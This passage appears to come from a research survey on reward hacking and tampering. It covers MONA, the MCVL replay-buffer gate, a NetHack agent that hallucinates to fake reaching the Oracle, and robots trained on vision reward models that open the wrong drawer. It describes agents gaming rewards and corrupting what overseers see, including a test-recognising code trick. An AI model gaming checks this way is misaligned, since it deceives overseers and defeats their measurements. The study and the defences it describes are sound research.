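The Camera Dropbox result has a related weakness. The researchers built the forecast from the ideal reward, but a designer who had the ideal reward could train on it directly. The experiment shows that the mechanism works when the forecast is good, and the noise tests show some tolerance for error, but neither shows how to get a good forecast for a task that nobody can specify.

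Heath tried to learn a forecast using two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the forecast was the difference between them. The best run never blocked the camera, but it did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the lack of camera blocking is weak evidence that the forecast worked.

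### Tricks that MONA leaves in place

MONA does not prevent tricks that earn reward in a single step. In the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, it removes every route from an action through a later state to a reward, but it leaves the route through the overseer's approval, so an agent still gains by making its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in a programming task, where a model could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

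An overseer who approves of a trick while watching it, as the hand's viewers did, will also forecast good results from it. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the MONA team, describes MONA as quite similar to RLHF, which typically also optimizes human approval one response at a time. MONA is therefore subject to the same errors of human judgement.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah defend the trade-off by arguing that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that tricks that fit into one action tend to do less harm. This defense depends on the size of a step, which the designer has to choose. They also accept that each step toward a long trick might happen to look best to the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that was behind the second box with the camera already blocked would still earn a reward of 1 for pushing that box in.

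MONA also reduces performance because it gives up plans that the overseer would not have foreseen, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of an AlphaGo move that top Go players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They recommended closer monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

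### Motion sensors that over-read

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies a fault in the reward of simulated robots. One of them, the four-legged Ant, earns reward mainly for moving forward. Real legged robots measure their motion with accelerometers, and a hard footfall can push an accelerometer past the top of its range, which inflates the estimate of speed. A policy rewarded for estimated speed can therefore earn more by stamping harder. The simulation reproduces this fault by giving the robot a bonus of 10 times the total contact force when that force exceeds 400 and forward speed exceeds 3.5.

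The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has a different imaginary sensor, which points at the ground and estimates speed from how quickly the ground moves through its image. The sensor overestimates speed when it gets too close to the ground. This fault begins when the front tip of the robot drops below −0.23 on the simulator's height scale at a speed above 6, and the robot then gets a bonus of 1 point for each millimetre of negative height. The study also includes the Reacher, a robot arm that gets a one-time bonus of 50 points for keeping its tip in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row, as if it were holding down a button that tampers with its reward.

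These models are crude because the researchers added the bonus straight to the reward instead of simulating an accelerometer or a camera. The bonuses are also very large, starting at about 4,000 points per step for the Ant and 230 for the HalfCheetah. A sensor that over-read the agents' speeds by a tenth would add less than a point.

The researchers trained each robot ten times with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and each robot learned to exploit the false reward. The arm found its button whenever the target it was reaching for happened to be in the right region. According to the study's project page, recorded returns rose sharply while true performance, which excludes the bonus, collapsed. The Ant did worse at its real task than an agent that never received the bonus, perhaps because a gait built around hard impacts is unstable.

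### Testing a lesson before learning it

TD3 learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples again and again. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. One entry with a bonus of 4,000 points can influence the policy for a long time. Modification-considering value learning, or MCVL, puts a gate in front of the buffer:

1. The robot first moves at random, which hardly ever triggers the fault. From this experience the program fits a reward model and begins to train a value function, which predicts the return that will follow.
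2. During training, the program compares each new reward with the model's prediction. If the two nearly agree, the entry goes into the buffer.
3. If they disagree, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains each for 10,000 updates, one with the new entry and one without it.
4. It runs both of the resulting policies in the simulator, 100 times each, and scores them with the reward model and value function as they stood before the new entry.
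5. If the copy that learned from the entry scores at least as well as the other, the entry goes into the buffer. If not, the program discards it and restarts the episode.

The score of a run of n steps is

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQₙ

where each R is a predicted reward, Q is the predicted value of everything after the last step, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The bonus appears in this score only if the reward model already predicts it. A copy of the Ant that has learned to stamp gets credit for its forward movement and none for the impacts, so if stamping has made it a worse runner, it scores lower and the program discards the entry.

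The reward model keeps learning from the buffer, so an accepted entry changes the standard for judging later entries. The gate applies the old standard to that change. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an earlier post, calls a version of this idea current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea into a working add-on for ordinary learning algorithms.

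MCVL does not reject an entry just because its reward is unexpected. In one of the study's gridworlds, the task is to move a box upwards, and one cell gives 5 extra points. MCVL rejects the entries that would teach the agent to use that cell when doing so means moving the box down, but accepts them all when the cell is at the top and doesn't interfere with the task. The long practice runs in step 3 are essential to this distinction. In a variant that compared policies before and after a single update, the behaviour changed only once the value function rated the trick highly, and by then the standard for judging the policies had shifted too.

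Opryshko and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. Suppose every score is within ε of the policy's true return. The comparison between two scores can then be wrong by at most 2ε, so the gate rejects any entry that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. If the simulator is exact and there are enough runs, ε is at most

ε_R × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × ε_Q

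where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. For the Ant, γ is 0.99 and n is 1,000, so the reward model's error counts about 100 times and the other term almost vanishes. A largest error of 0.1 per step would guarantee protection only against losses of more than 20 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because both copies share most of the same errors. But the guarantee covers one decision at a time, and a series of small losses could get through.

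### How well the gate worked

On all three robots, MCVL performed about as well as an agent with access to the true reward. On the HalfCheetah its average was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for the arm, 3 times for the Ant and 4.2 times for the HalfCheetah.

The researchers also tried a simpler method with no gate, which freezes the reward model after the random phase and ignores the observed rewards from then on. It matched the agent with the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three with robots, which makes the results above less impressive. The robot experiments therefore show that a reward model from before the fault can protect against it, but not that the gate is necessary.

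Other experiments give stronger support for the gate. In a gridworld where a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the ungated method did worse in nine of ten runs than the worst run with the true reward, while MCVL performed about as well as the true-reward runs. A policy can also exploit errors in a frozen reward model. In one of the Ant runs, the ungated policy did so until its predicted return was far higher than any real return could be, and its true performance collapsed.

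In the tomato garden, the most telling test for observation tampering, a bucket makes every plant look watered. In the robot tests, only the reward was false, so a score based on predicted rewards could ignore the fault, but the bucket falsifies the observations themselves. MCVL avoided it only because the researchers supplied a simulator that tracked the true state of the plants, which would already tell an overseer what the cameras failed to show.

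The method also fails if the early data already reward the wrong behaviour, because the reward model will learn to predict high reward for it and the gate will let it through. Small exploits may pass unchecked too, because for the Ant and HalfCheetah the gate ignores any reward within 2 points of the prediction. A sensor that over-read by a tenth would fall within that margin. Each check of an entry for these robots takes up to 200,000 simulated steps, which is possible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. A physical robot would need an accurate learned model of its own movements, and the researchers tested a learned model only in the box-moving gridworld.

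### Removing the incentive without detecting the tampering

MONA and MCVL both keep rewards from reinforcing tampering. MONA does not credit the push that blocked the camera with the later reward for the second box, and MCVL keeps the false bonus out of the data from which the policy learns. Neither method determines whether a sensor's reading is true. MCVL detects surprising rewards, but it then checks whether learning from them would make the policy worse by its existing standard, and false rewards from a faulty sensor can pass that check. If either method fails, the overseer gets no warning.

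A commenter on Armstrong's original post suggested ending the episode whenever something blocks the camera's view. That would catch the trick immediately, but it could also stop an agent that was pushing its one permitted box along the bottom row. A separate check like this would complement either method, provided it doesn't become a training signal that the agent learns to evade.

Neither group of researchers tested its method on the other's task, where it would probably fail. Once the Ant is running fast enough, a hard stamp earns its 4,000 points in the same step, so optimizing one step at a time would not remove the incentive to stamp. An overseer's forecast on the scale of the normal rewards could not outweigh that incentive. In Camera Dropbox, a reward model trained on episodes with a working camera would learn that a box in the hole is worth 1. It would probably predict the same for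 a second box, and because the reward would match that prediction, MCVL would let the agent learn from it.

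## The game-playing agent that hallucinated its goal

In 2023 a team from Meta and the research institute Mila trained an agent to play the video game NetHack. The agent was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. Instead it stayed near the entrance, ate a hallucinogenic monster and waited until the game displayed some other creature as the Oracle. Nobody had planted the fault it exploited, whereas researchers planted the faults in the Camera Dropbox and stamping Ant experiments.

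### The Oracle task

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. It generates new levels for each game, so memorizing a route doesn't help. The screen is a grid of text symbols. The player's character is an @, a mold is an F and a corpse is a %. Different kinds of creatures can share a symbol, but the game also has a code number for each kind, so a program can distinguish the Oracle from anyone else drawn as an @.

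To reach the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels five and nine, an agent has to find several staircases, survive the monsters on the way and search each level. The research version of the game gives it 50 points for arriving and no partial credit. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (D'Oro, 2023) explains that the program registers an arrival when a cell near the agent shows the Oracle's symbol. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the map shows what is really there.

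An agent that never reaches the Oracle never receives the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Before 2023, no method had made meaningful progress on the task without demonstrations by human players.

### A second reward from a language model

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) added a second reward for signs of progress. NetHack prints a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20 percent of its screens. The researchers took 500,000 pairs of screens from games played by earlier agents and asked the language model Llama 2 which message in each pair suggested better play, if either did. They instructed it to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

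A smaller network then learned to predict these preferences, using the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices. Llama 2 judged only pairs of messages, without access to the map or the agent's actions, and it finished before the agent's training began.

If r is the network's score for a message, and N is the number of times that message has appeared in the current game, the message reward is

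r / N³ if r is above the median, and 0 otherwise

The agent trains on the weighted sum

10 × task reward + 0.1 × message reward

A message with a score of 2 adds 0.2 to the sum the first time it appears, 0.025 the second time and less than 0.01 the third, so the agent gains little by repeating itself. Reaching the Oracle adds 500, as much as 2,500 such messages appearing for the first time. The message reward therefore matters mainly before the agent has found a way to trigger the task reward.

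### From the yellow mold to the Oracle

With both rewards, the agent learned the following routine:

1. It stays on the first level and survives for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold.
3. It eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. The game now displays monsters as randomly chosen creatures, perhaps a Yeti.
4. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking.
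5. The displayed creature keeps changing. When it happens to be the Oracle, the program declares the task complete.

The message reward probably helped with the second and third steps. Reports of kills and the game's question about whether to eat a corpse on the floor were among the messages that earned the most reward. An agent that often kills monsters and often answers yes will eventually eat a yellow mold. The fourth step goes against the agent's usual habits, since fighting normally earns message reward.

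A reader commenting on D'Oro's post doubted that the last step could work as described. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so if the display picks one at random each turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle within n turns is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ

This probability reaches 30 percent only after 137 turns, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long beside a hostile monster. One of the paper's two lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and found that pressing Enter makes the display pick a new creature without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent can press Enter until the Oracle appears, and by the formula a thousand presses succeed 93 percent of the time. The research version of the game deducts a little for key presses that don't advance the clock, but at the originally published rate of 0.001 points per press, a thousand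 presses lose 1 point and success earns 50.

A second reader asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. Someone who had talked to the author replied that the agent had found it through reinforcement learning. This fits the training method, since the language model only compared messages and could not propose a plan.

### A success rate that looked like progress

The agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games, averaged over ten training runs. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the case in 2026, give 40 percent. Either figure would have been a breakthrough on a task where earlier methods had made no progress. The researchers discovered the trick only because they were curious how the successful policies played. They found that the agent almost never went past the first level.

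They then changed the rule so that success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained under this rule with both rewards still sometimes found the Oracle, though less often than before. The method could therefore produce an agent capable of the real task, and the original agent hallucinated because that was an easier way to earn the reward.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The researchers wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. The agent trained with this prompt went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. When the task was to maximize the game's score, the two prompts led to similar performance.

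Klissarov and colleagues trace the difference in behaviour to the prompt, which changes the preferences, which in turn change the reward. Nobody could have predicted the outcome by reading the two prompts. The experiment compared only two wordings, so it shows that the behaviour can depend on small details, but not how often a prompt leads to hallucination. The faulty check was still in place under the second prompt, and the agent might have found it with further training, so the second prompt can't be considered a fix.

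### One display for the agent and the check

Hallucination in NetHack changes how monsters are displayed without changing the monsters themselves. When a jackal is displayed as the Oracle, the game's memory still correctly records it as a jackal. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the kind of monster belongs to the state Sₜ, and whether the agent is hallucinating belongs to Θₜ, which determines how the state appears. Eating the mold changes Θₜ. It also counts as tampering by their rough test, because if someone replaced the jackal with a newt, a hallucinating agent's display would go on showing random creatures.

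The success check used the same display as the agent and had no other access to the game's state, so whatever corrupted the agent's view also corrupted the overseer's. The bucket in the tomato garden worked the same way, but the designers of that world put it there to expose the problem. NetHack's hallucinations are an ordinary part of the game, written decades before anyone used its map to compute a reward.

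In the diamond gridworld, a shared lens made tampering harder because an agent that covered it still had to find its way to the goal area. But the NetHack agent had nothing left to do that required an accurate view. It could not tell which monster it was standing next to, but any monster would do, and pressing Enter kept it safe. The game ended as soon as the false symbol appeared, before the agent's poor view could cause it trouble.

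While the agent hallucinates, the map on the screen is false, but the line at the bottom accurately shows the word "Hallu". A person who saw that word would have known to distrust the map, but the check ignored that line.

### Two harmless rewards and a harmful sum

Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own can lead to bad behaviour when added together. Of the three agents they compared, only the one trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to hallucinate. The agent trained only on the task reward learned nothing, the agent trained only on the message reward played cautiously, and neither ever found the Oracle.

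The message reward seems fairly harmless by itself. Agents trained on the game's score killed their own pet in 99 percent of games, because doing so earns points. Agents trained on the message reward killed their pet in 33 percent of games, with large differences between runs, and still scored higher.

The task reward contained the flaw from the start, and it looked harmless only because an agent trained on it alone was too weak to find the flaw. The agent learned the skills it lacked from the message reward, including how to survive for thousands of turns, kill monsters and try things out. A better explorer trained without the message reward would have had the same incentive to hallucinate. Adding the rewards was one way to get a capable agent, and the name "composition" draws attention away from the faulty check.

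Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such flaws, since stronger search may find ones that earlier methods missed. A test with a weak agent is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to use with a strong one.

The evidence is mixed on whether the language model's size matters. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with the 13-billion and 7-billion versions. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with the newer Llama 3.1 in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* and saw no significant difference on this task between 70 billion parameters and 8 billion. The smaller Llama 3.1 model may already contain enough knowledge of NetHack.

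Another case in Dharna and colleagues' collection suggests that more skill does not always lead to more tampering. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft with a reward for obtaining items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player never made it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it. An agent pretrained on a broad range of human play learned the glitch and failed to progress even to a wooden pickaxe. An agent pretrained on the first minutes of human games, when players often make real tools, did not get stuck on the glitch.

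The researchers' explanation is that an agent can go on to earn larger rewards with real tools, and a phantom crafting table doesn't help it do so. The Oracle task doesn't correct the agent in this way because it ends at the first success. If the agent had then needed something from the Oracle, such as an answer to a question, a jackal could not have supplied it.

### Which extra reading would have exposed the trick

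The simplest addition is the depth of the dungeon level, which the game reports as a number. Hallucination changes how monsters look but not this number, so depth provides an independent check on a monster's appearance. A rule that accepted the Oracle only on levels five to nine would have rejected every success on level one. Even without a new rule, logging the depth at each success would have shown the researchers that something was wrong.

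Checking depth alone is still not enough, because an agent could walk down to level six, eat a yellow mold there and hallucinate as before. It would have done much of the intended work without finding the Oracle. The dungeon also has two branches, and only one contains the Oracle, so an agent at the right depth may be in the wrong branch.

The researchers tried a rule that rejects success during hallucination, which closes this gap. The rule addresses a cause they already knew about, and would not prevent a false Oracle from appearing some other way. The most direct solution is to read the neighbouring monster's true identity from the game's memory rather than from the display.

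| What the check reads | False Oracle on level 1 | False Oracle on level 6 | Real Oracle, agent not hallucinating | Real Oracle, agent hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the map | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Usually rejects |
| Symbol and depth | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Usually rejects |
| Symbol and hallucination status | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| True identity of the monster | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

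The last column shows a second fault in the original check. A hallucinating agent that reached the real Oracle would usually get no reward, because the display would show the Oracle as something else.

The true identity can be read only because NetHack keeps a complete record of its own state. An overseer watching a physical robot has no such record and has to rely on readings like depth, which give partial information but aren't affected by the trick. Such a reading is easy to choose once someone has described the trick. Before that, the designers would have needed to ask what else must be true if the agent has really reached the Oracle, and check at least one of those things.

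The original check stayed in use. Zheng and colleagues mention that agents can solve the Oracle task by reward hacking, but include the task "for completeness" and report success rates on it. Their best new method matched Motif on every task except this one, where it scored lower. On the unmodified task, a lower score could mean either that their agent was worse at finding the Oracle or that it hallucinated less often.

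## Robots trained on the scores of a vision model

Unlike in NetHack, someone has to watch each attempt by a physical robot and decide whether it worked. Robotics researchers increasingly do this with a visual reward model, a trained model that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. Policies trained on these scores also learn from the scores that are wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CRITICHACK* that a robot can get better at its task while also learning to perform it on the wrong object.

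### Replacing the human viewer

Real robots have usually learned from people who label every attempt by hand or from scoring rules that engineers tune by trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that this labour has severely limited reinforcement learning on physical robots. They trained two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, to score a video of an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task complete).

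Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a successful attempt to put a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. This gave them about 45,000 scored examples for training.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested it 20 times on each. With human labels, its success rate rose from 5 to 75 percent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10 to 90 percent at opening a drawer. With the larger model, RoboReward-8B, it reached 50 percent on the first task and 80 percent on the second. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, it reached only 10 and 45 percent.

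Lee and colleagues show some of the Gemini model's mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When they asked it to describe that video, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that did open the drawer, and 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with the monkey apparently still in the air above the towel. Lee and colleagues chose these examples, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

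Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a rival model on more than a million videos of robots and people. For each frame, Robometer estimates the task's progress and the probability that the robot has succeeded. It was also trained to identify the better attempt in a pair of videos, so it could learn from failed attempts that nobody had scored. In one test on a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for the smaller RoboReward model. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

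### How a scoring error becomes a target

A scoring error on a fixed set of videos slightly lowers the vision model's accuracy. During training, however, the policy changes in response to the scores, so errors that raise its score become more frequent.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut. Its only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no output on whether the task was complete. The model often output yes too early, for example when the arm had just picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

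False positives do more harm here than false negatives because they reward the policy for stopping before the task is done. A false negative withholds reward from a real success, which only slows learning.

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction given to the model. A second vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and at the mistakes made under the current wording, then proposes a new one. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

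(share of unfinished clips correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips correctly accepted)

On a task that involves moving a can, the original wording accepted every finished clip but also 26.1 percent of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749. The best new wording accepted none of the unfinished clips but only 68.8 percent of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. A wording that always produced "no" would score 1.000, and the search can get stuck there, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points.

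Policies trained with the new wordings did better in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 percent higher than with the original wording. But the clips used to choose the wording all came from expert demonstrations, cut off at different points. A policy in training makes mistakes that no expert makes, so a false positive rate of zero on those clips doesn't guarantee a rate of zero during training.

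Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) built SOLE-R1, a reward model that reasons in words about what changed between video frames. When they trained a version only on expert videos and reversed segments of them, policies exploited its errors much more often. They also compared SOLE-R1 with general-purpose models on 40 tasks, using robots that started from random behaviour. The robots succeeded at least 50 percent of the time on 24 tasks when scored by SOLE-R1, on seven when scored by GPT-5 and on five when scored by Gemini. The failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly reward hacking, where predicted progress was high but the robots rarely succeeded.

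### The wrong drawer

In all these cases, measuring true success would have revealed the problem. Luo and colleagues looked for a problem that this measurement would miss. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at its task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. They took these labels from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never received.

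The researchers took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further in five separate runs of 5,040 attempts each. The reward was the success probability that Robometer gave for the last of eight frames. Five control runs differed only in the reward, which was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers also did three runs with RoboReward-8B. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions, then ran some of the policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet.

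| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, with an increase in all five runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

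Most of the new wrong-drawer failures replaced other kinds of failure. In a second study with another starting policy, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training on Robometer. Among attempts that had previously failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

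The real arm made 120 attempts for each row of the table. Wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 percentage points more common after training on Robometer than after training on true completion, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25 points. All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the behavior carries over to a real cabinet, but not that training on real images would produce it.

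### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, developers usually check that the reward model can distinguish successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was barely above chance, at 0.539, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

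The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that achieved little. Against those other failures the AUROC was 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be 0.76 because the easy failures outnumber these hard ones.

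Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts under different instructions. Under the instruction "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt averaged below 0.02, so the score depends on the type of task. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.602. Robometer's score evidently depends very little on which drawer the instruction names.

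The other usual check is whether task success rises during training, and here it did. Lee and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. The drawer result doesn't contradict this, because success rose, but the success rate doesn't show what the robot does in failed attempts.

### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer result with a standard formula. Suppose training looks for the policy with the highest value of

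average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed, and β sets how strongly training discourages such changes. The best policy then gives each attempt a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × exp(r/β)

where r is the attempt's score. When β is large, training has only a weak effect, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Let p be the share of attempts that end in some outcome, m their mean score and M the mean score of all attempts. Adding up the new probabilities of those attempts, and dividing by the total so that all shares sum to 1, gives

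new share = p × (1 + m/β) / (1 + M/β) ≈ p × (1 + (m − M)/β)

So an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is higher than the overall mean, and less common if it is lower. Robometer's mean scores for the starting policy were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With β set to 10 for illustration, the formula gives:

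| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Difference from 0.32 | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 17.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 14.5% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 67.8% |

Successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common, replacing attempts that achieved little. This can happen even if Robometer scores the right drawer higher than the wrong one, because opening the wrong drawer only has to score better than most of what the robot was doing before.

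Training changes the policy much more than this small step does, so the researchers applied the full exponential formula to the starting policy's attempts, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. Over eight runs, including three repeats, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula probably underestimated wrong-drawer failures because it can only reweight attempts the starting policy already made, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

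Stronger optimization can produce a different result because the very highest scores then matter most. This happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice that collapse more easily than the milder failure.

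### Two cubes and a block

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A wrong stack therefore took the place of a correct one, so the relevant comparison was between the mean scores of wrong and correct stacks, rather than between wrong stacks and all other attempts.

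Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted what would happen in three arrangements. In two, the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. In the third, training alternated between that decoy and a blue one.

| Arrangement | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | More common | 20% → 69% |
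| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | Not more common | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | Not more common | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. With near-red decoys, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. After training, the robot therefore stacked the decoy when it was in that position, and usually stacked the target correctly when the target was there. Success rose to 88 and 84 percent in the two harmless arrangements, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the reward model was excellent.

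The choice of comparison affects the result. The mean score of all attempts was 0.34 in the second arrangement and 0.30 in the third. Wrong stacks scored above both means, so the drawer version of the rule would have raised two false alarms. To apply the rule correctly, the researchers had to know that their policy chose cubes by position.

### A check before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so developers can use it before they commit to a reward model. Luo and colleagues recommend four steps:

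1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model, or repair it, if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with. On the drawer task these are all attempts, and on the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

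Robometer fails this check for the drawer because 0.61 is higher than 0.32. RoboReward-8B also fails, with a mean of 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 for all attempts. The check predicted correctly in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. In videos of the real arm before training, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the same incentive exists with real images.

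The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the attempts, or a person can label them from videos of a real robot. In the restricted drawer experiments with Robometer, the check also did better than AUROC, the accuracy figure it is meant to supplement. The difference between the mean score of wrong-drawer failures and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those failures grew, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures.

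The check's main limitation is that someone has to name the bad outcome in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it at least occasionally. It is easy to foresee a robot opening the wrong drawer, but not the NetHack agent's trick. An untrained agent would also almost never have completed that trick, so there would have been nothing for the check to score in its early games. The check can detect a known weakness in the reward model, but passing it doesn't show that the reward is safe to optimize.

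### Putting the other objects back

A reward model that fails the check needs to assign scores differently. Gentler training only slows the problem, since wrong-drawer failures had already increased at the earliest checkpoint the researchers tested. Comparing the scores under two instructions doesn't help either. When the researchers subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", wrong-drawer failures usually scored higher than successes.

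Their repair removes the evidence that leads Robometer to give an undeserved score. After each simulated attempt, the program re-renders the eight frames that Robometer would receive, with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position and the robot and the named object where they were. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new images show the upper drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still closed.

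This lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Three training runs on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks fell from 20 percent to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained on the original Robometer scores, and succeeded about as often.

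Two further experiments show that the method depends on putting the objects back. When the program rendered the images again without moving anything, the wrong-object failures returned on both tasks. The researchers also tried giving no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. On the drawer task, the starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so this rule denied reward to nearly every success. After training with the rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

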